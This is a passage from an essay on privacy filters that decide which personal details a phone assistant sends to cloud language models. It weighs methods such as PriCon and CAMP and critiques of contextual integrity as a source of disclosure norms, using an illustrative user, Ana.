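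Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks that the local models couldn't solve reliably alone. They asked the cloud model to guess the setting and the kind of calculation. Its first guess was right 93 to 99 percent of the time when the device had only removed sensitive values, and 3 to 30 percent of the time when the device hid the real request among 5 or 20 decoys. It was never right under PriCon's full protection, which combines a mathematical version of the request with a cover story. The mathematical version without the cover story still limited correct first guesses to 3 percent, so a provider that recognized the story as false would gain little.

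The full protection took about seven rounds of consultation instead of one and used about seven times as many tokens as removing the sensitive values. Every method solved every task, so the test doesn't measure whether the disguise would reduce accuracy on harder problems. One of the "local" models was GPT-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so a model small enough for a phone might write worse disguises.

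PriCon protects the whole exchange, including follow-up questions, but it can't help Ana find a dentist. Wang and colleagues say it suits tasks where the device can separate the method from the setting, but not questions about a particular drug. Ana needs facts about real dentists, and a cloud model that receives a request for florists will return florists. Decoys would suit her better, because her phone could also ask for an optician and a podiatrist, then ignore those results. But if she kept searching for dentists and the decoys changed each time, the provider could tell which request was real.

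### What a broader check would have to store

A governor needs data on how common each trait is and which traits tend to occur together before it can judge a whole payload. The phone's maker could supply rough figures. Suppose the details in a payload must fit at least 1,000 people. Ana's search for a specialist can't omit her condition, so the phone would have to withhold both her insurer and her free hours, which would leave 4,000 people who fit. She would then get a longer list that included specialists who don't take her insurance.

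Judging several payloads together also requires a record of what the phone has sent. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, describes a filter with such a record for a single conversation. It stores the type of each personal detail, the original text and the turn in which it first appeared. After each message it calculates

score = Σ w(v) × (1 + 0.3 × deg(v)),

where v is a type of detail, w(v) is its weight, and deg(v) is the number of other types that have appeared. A name and a location together score 1.43, and a medical condition raises the score to 3.12. Once the score reaches a threshold, set at 2 in the main test, CAMP replaces the real values throughout the conversation with invented ones. It restores the real values in the cloud model's answer.

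Panjwani tested this on four scripted conversations. Presidio let three to six types of real detail through, while CAMP reportedly let none through. CAMP's result can apply only to messages sent after the score reached the threshold. A name and a location alone score too little to trigger a replacement, so the provider would already have received both. CAMP also counts types instead of values, so Ana's home and office would count as one location. If CAMP replaced her city with an invented one, the replacement would be useless in her search for a dentist.

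Ana's phone would need a record that lasted beyond one conversation. For every payload, it would have to store the recipient, the date, the task, the person each unit concerned and the exact wording it sent. A running total wouldn't be enough, because sending the same insurer's name twice reveals nothing new, and the phone can detect the repetition only if it has stored the name.

Such a log would be a dated record of Ana's illnesses, money worries and plans. A thief or a suspicious partner could find it all on one device, even if she had divided her requests among several companies. PriCon's store of past tasks creates a similar risk, because it includes the keys for translating the disguised problems back. If the log became part of the working state, the controller might also copy parts of it into later payloads.

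The phone can reduce these risks by keeping the log separate from the working state and storing only the versions it sent, not the originals. It can delete an entry once it has proof that the provider has deleted the request. If a server keeps nothing and can't link one request to the next, the phone doesn't need a log for that server.

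## Who decides the norms the filter applies

Ana's phone sends the cloud model her neighbourhood but withholds her mother's chemotherapy because somebody wrote a rule, set a threshold or labelled some examples. Premise 5 is that this person had the standing to do so and that the people affected have good reason to accept the result. Nissenbaum's legitimacy test bears mainly on the second claim. It depends on a norm's effects, not on who wrote it, so a phone maker's rule could pass. But someone has to apply the test, and none of the nine studies that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu audited attempted to.

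### Six sources of authority

A designer can take the norm from any of six sources, and each has some claim to authority.

| Source of the norm | Its claim to authority | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's prompt, such as an instruction to share only what helps with the task | The developer can state the rule, defend it and correct it | The developer has a commercial interest in the outcome, and the people affected had no say |
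| Calibration for task success | It serves one real interest, the user's wish for a useful answer | It gives no weight to other people's interests |
| Labels from a language model | They may reflect expectations that are common in the model's training text | Nobody can tell whose expectations they are, or whether those expectations deserve to hold |
| Statutes | Elected legislators weighed competing interests in public | Laws such as HIPAA cover hospitals and insurers, not what a phone tells a language model |
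| Surveys | They show what ordinary people expect | A majority may approve of an unfair norm or reject a justified one |
| The user's own choices | People have a strong claim to decide about their own information | Ana has no such claim over her mother's information |

When GPT-5 gave the same label in all three of its roles for the CIMemories benchmark, that agreement was much weaker evidence of consensus than three people accepting the norm would be.

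Surveys at least take people's views into account, but their results can count against a justified norm or in favor of an oppressive one. Respondents may reject a doctor's duty to report certain diseases, for example, although it serves the purposes of health care. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also quote Nissenbaum's warning that norms may reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others", and a survey would record such norms as ordinary expectations.

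### Calibration as a choice of norm

PrivScope's calibration looks like neutral measurement, because a program adds detail until practice searches succeed. But a level of detail usually works for some users and fails for others, so somebody has to decide how often a search must succeed. Suppose a phone maker runs 100 practice searches for a dentist, one for each of 100 users, and gets these invented results:

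| Location sent | Searches that return a usable list |
|---|---|
| Region | 55 |
| City | 84 |
| Neighbourhood | 93 |
| Exact address | 95 |

A maker that requires 80 successes sends the city, and one that requires 90 sends the neighbourhood. The step from city to neighbourhood gives 9 more users a usable list, but all 100 reveal more about where they live. If a usable list is worth b to a user and the extra precision costs each user c, the benefits exceed the costs only if

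9b > 100c, or b > 11.1c.

By this reckoning, a maker that chooses the neighbourhood assumes that a usable list is worth more than eleven times the loss of privacy. The test results can't show whether that is true, and they don't show whether the arrangement is fair. The nine users might all live in very large cities, in which case the phone could send the neighbourhood only in those cities.

Seeam and colleagues' formula rests on a stronger assumption. It selects the least detail with which the search still works, so it always puts the search's success ahead of privacy, even when accepting a slightly worse list would prevent a large loss of privacy. That ranking may be reasonable for a dentist's location, but it is a norm that didn't come from measurement alone.

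### Why careful analysts disagree

A conscientious maker could use Nissenbaum's evaluation to test the filter's thresholds, but several critics doubt that this would produce a single answer. Rule (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* that most social norms, especially those about privacy, are volatile and disputed, and that analysts favour readings that fit the values they already hold. He thinks this flexibility helped make the theory attractive to policymakers who wanted to defuse conflicts.

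Michael Birnhack, a legal scholar, made a similar objection in a 2011 review of Nissenbaum's book. He wrote that many stages of her procedure require normative judgements, which depend on the person making them. He also praised the book, and its publisher's page quotes his verdict that it "breaks new paths".

Prégent gives an example from libraries. The Library Bill of Rights, a code for American librarians, supports keeping borrowing records confidential. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA Patriot Act allowed the government to obtain them. Nissenbaum treats confidentiality as the prevailing norm, but an analyst more worried about security might choose government access instead. The example is a weaker objection than Prégent suggests, because Nissenbaum's presumption favours the older norm, which here is confidentiality. It still shows that two informed people could disagree about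 whether the newer norm should replace the older one.

The purposes of a context may not settle the matter either. Nissenbaum says the purposes of American health care include curing illness and relieving suffering. Prégent replies that much of the system is a market, so someone could argue that its dominant values are efficiency and getting drugs to patients quickly. Ana's symptoms should go only where they help treat her on the first view, but letting an AI company study them might count as serving health care on the second.

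Prégent also argues that the theory can judge a technology only in retrospect if it is *socially disruptive*, meaning that it overturns the norms and values of its setting. Until new norms settle, an analyst has no firm norms to apply. Assistants that pass personal facts to language models may be such a technology, and their designers have to choose a rule now. The objection is weaker for familiar tasks. Looking for a dentist has the same purpose whether Ana uses a telephone directory or a language model, so the purposes of health care can still guide the designer.

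### Who gains from an open-ended test

If the test leaves room for argument, the side with more resources may get its way. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), imagines a neutral judge applying the theory to a dispute between a data-collecting company and an individual. The judge receives a long, unranked list of values, including autonomy, democracy, efficiency, security and the pursuit of wealth. The theory doesn't specify whether the purposes of the context outweigh these general values.

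The context is open to argument too. Diamantis thinks people who search with Google can accurately be described, in a sense, as researchers in something like a library, as customers of a service, or as a product that Google sells to advertisers. Nissenbaum used the library comparison to defend the confidentiality of searches, but Google's lawyers could use it to argue that the company may demand identification before anyone searches. Diamantis had to show his driver's licence to get a library card, and using a false one would have been a crime.

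Diamantis expects companies to win such arguments over time. They can pay for lawyers and technical experts, they take the same position in every case, and they design the platforms whose context the judge has to describe. The maker of Ana's phone has a further advantage because it writes the rule without having to persuade a judge.

He also describes a *one-way ratchet*. A company can slightly change a practice that a judge wrongly forbids and try again, but individuals can't easily reopen the question when a judge wrongly permits one, and people get used to the practice. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan describe a similar process in *Privacy Nicks* (2024), where repeated small intrusions keep moving the threshold for rejecting new ones. In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum conceded that her theory appears to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice", though she hoped that robust social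 contexts would prevent such shifts.

A governor's rules could also drift towards disclosure without anyone intending it. If the governor withholds too much, Ana gets a poor list of dentists and complains, and the maker loosens the rule in the next update. She never finds out when it sends too much, because the list is good. To counter this, the maker would have to check for over-disclosure without waiting for complaints, as regularly as it responds to failed searches.

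Diamantis suggests three repairs to contextual integrity: describing the context from one party's point of view, ranking the values, and prohibiting some practices outright. He doubts that the result would still be the same theory. A phone maker need not worry about this, because it needs a rule it can defend more than a pure theory. It could describe each context from the point of view of the person the information is about, which would protect Ana's mother as well as Ana.

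### People whom the usual norm does not protect

In *The Politics of Privacy Theories*, McDonald and Forte (2020) argue that privileged members of a group usually set its norms. They use *vulnerable* to describe people who are more likely to suffer privacy violations and are hurt more by them, such as immigrants, survivors of domestic abuse and people with HIV. For instance, using a real name on a social network is an ordinary norm, but it can deprive some people of opportunities or drive them off the network.

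Their main case concerns Wikipedia and other volunteer projects. In interviews, a medical student said she had stopped writing about women's health because of the reactions. An Iranian contributor asked braver friends abroad to post anything that might seem political. The organisations running these projects saw anonymity mainly as a way to make it easy for newcomers to start. English Wikipedia's contributors rarely raised concerns like the student's when they discussed anonymity, because people with such concerns tended to stay out of those discussions.

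The same could happen when a phone maker tests its filter on typical users. Sending their neighbourhood might be harmless for nearly all of them. For a woman who has fled a violent partner, the neighbourhood and a request for a locksmith could reveal roughly where she is hiding. She is unlikely to join a user panel, and her case would barely change an average over 100 practice searches.

Critics charge that settled norms favour the powerful, and Nissenbaum replies that her evaluation is as likely as any to expose such norms. McDonald and Forte cite an argument that weakens this reply. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued against Walzer, whose work Nissenbaum drew on, that the more completely one group dominates a society, the less likely dissenting ideas are to appear. An evaluator in such a society may therefore find nothing to question. Van de Poel also pointed out in *Socially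 Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022) that the theory may miss some morally relevant effects of technology.

Still, Nissenbaum's test requires an evaluator to consider who gains and who loses, which a test of shared understandings would not. The woman's interests can count even if most users have never thought about them, as long as the evaluator knows she exists. A maker would therefore have to seek out people like her, or organisations that work with them, before setting the levels.

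### Whether a narrow subtask helps

A defender can also reply that every rival theory is vague in places. People argue about what counts as consent or as a public place, and Diamantis accepts that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available. People who disagree about hard cases can still agree about easy ones. For example, none of these critics interprets the theory in a way that warrants disclosing a relative's chemotherapy in a search for dentists.

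A narrow subtask makes more cases easy. Diamantis's judge has to characterise everything people do with a search engine, while the designer of a governor can consider one search for a dentist, a short list of facts and one social domain. Most of what the phone stores is plainly irrelevant to that search, and for those facts the subtask does reduce the indeterminacy.

It does much less for facts that would improve the answer a little, such as Ana's insurer or her exact symptoms. Whether those are disclosed depends on how the controller words the subtask and how good an answer the designer demands. The designer has already weighed the values that Diamantis's judge would have to weigh, by writing a prompt or setting a threshold. Unlike a vague phrase in a statute, which leads to public argument, a vague phrase in a prompt may go unnoticed, and the company can change it overnight.

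A filter's maker could publish the prompts, levels of detail and required success rates behind its choice. Critics could then dispute whether improving nine lists justifies disclosing a hundred more precise locations. Publication wouldn't make the norm legitimate, but outsiders can't evaluate the norm without it.

### Predicting what a user would choose

The maker could avoid much of this dispute by letting each user decide. This is the idea behind privacy as control, which Birnhack (2024) defends in *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)*. He describes it as each person's ability to decide whether, when and how to disclose personal data, but acknowledges that people have little such control in practice, especially against companies whose business depends on data. A phone that learned its owner's preferences might restore some of that control.

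*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, 2015) describes a field study of 36 people whose Android phones recorded when apps used protected data such as location. At least 80 percent of the participants would have blocked at least one request, and overall they considered more than a third of requests invasive.

For a larger study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) collected data from 131 people's phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, users answered a prompt about whether they would have allowed an app's recent request for data. They wanted to block 60 percent of the requests they were shown. The phones also recorded which app was on the screen, whether the app making the request was visible, and habits such as how the owner locked the phone.

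The researchers used these records to train a program that predicts the user's answer and asks only when the prediction is uncertain. It matched users' decisions 96.8 percent of the time. The usual method, which asks the first time an app wants a kind of data and then reuses the answer, matched them 84 percent of the time. The 2015 study had found that this method did not meet users' expectations more than half the time, so these figures probably depend heavily on which requests a study samples.

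Both studies draw on contextual integrity and use the circumstances of a request more carefully than earlier permission systems did. But Wijesekera and colleagues treat a flow as a violation when it defies the user's expectations. Under Nissenbaum's theory, we must also judge whether those expectations are justified. The program also considered how often people visited encrypted websites, which may help predict an answer but doesn't make a flow appropriate.

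A program that perfectly predicts what a user will allow could still apply the wrong norm. If Ana never minds sending her mother's medical details, an accurate program will learn to send them. McDonald and Forte argue that people who seem not to care about privacy often feel powerless to protect it. A program trained on choices they made out of resignation would learn to share information they would rather keep private.

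A filter can use both the user's preferences and social norms if it applies each where the case for it is strongest. Ana's preference should be enough to keep her own insurer's name on the phone, even if most people would send it, because she is the one who would get a worse list. Her preference can also justify sending more about herself than the default allows, but not more about her mother.

### What it costs to ask

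When neither a norm nor a prediction is clear, the phone can prompt the user, but it may do so too often. Wijesekera and colleagues criticised an earlier design that left 10 percent of permission decisions to the user, because it would have interrupted people every three minutes. That implies apps requested permission about every 18 seconds. They warn that people who get too many prompts, or prompts about trivial risks, stop paying attention to the serious ones.

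A governor would ask far less often, because a user delegates fewer tasks than apps make requests for data. If Ana's phone delegates 20 subtasks a day with six units each, the governor makes 120 decisions a day. If it asked her about 10 percent of them, she would get 12 questions, which is probably too many. At 2 percent, she would get two or three.

Choosing those two or three is harder than it was for the Android program, which relied on its own confidence score. Language models tend to overstate their confidence, so a governor that asked only when its model reported low confidence would miss some of its worst mistakes. A fixed trigger would be safer, such as asking about any unit that concerns another person and that the phone can't make anonymous.

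The phone should also ask when it is about to disclose the information, and name the recipient and the task. A general question during set-up would give Ana little idea of what she was agreeing to. Reusing her answer for a different task would have the same weakness as asking only on first use.

### The case against a general filter

In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) doubt that one filter can serve every request. They call contextual integrity "a distant ideal" for tools that protect prompts. Of the 31 research papers they reviewed on such tools, more than three-quarters proposed methods for all uses of language models, and more than half didn't discuss their limitations. All 11 publicly available tools they examined were for general chatbot use.

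Ganesh and colleagues use invented users to show how privacy needs differ. Tao, who is not a native English speaker, wants quick help with casual emails and would accept light redaction. Sasha handles confidential company documents and needs strong protection and accurate answers. Ganesh and colleagues argue that users would need to understand a good deal about privacy to use a tool that could adapt to both, while a tool anyone could use would be too rigid. They think this conflict is inherent and that better technology won't remove it.

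That conclusion is too strong. A capable local model could recognise that Sasha's document is confidential without Sasha teaching it about privacy, so adapting to a domain needn't burden the user. The remaining difficulty is who has the authority to choose among a domain's competing norms, because the phone can't settle that just by recognising that a request belongs to medicine or employment.

They also question the reply that an imperfect general filter is better than none, because people who trust it may share more than they otherwise would. This risk is serious for a governor because Ana can't easily see what it let through.

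One of their remedies is to teach users about privacy. McDonald and Forte had already criticised this approach for placing the burden on people who have no control over the systems they use. For example, Ana could learn exactly how her phone blurs her address and still be unable to change how much it blurs.

Their proposal to separate applications is more promising. They cite ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare as examples of keeping medical uses apart, without endorsing the use of language models in medicine. A phone could have a separate module for medical bookings, with rules that clinicians, patients and groups representing vulnerable people had examined beforehand. These reviewers could decide how precise a location to send and when to ask about a relative. They could not examine every other request Ana might make, so the phone would still depend on its maker's general default for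 a letter to her landlord or a plan for Daniel's walking holiday.
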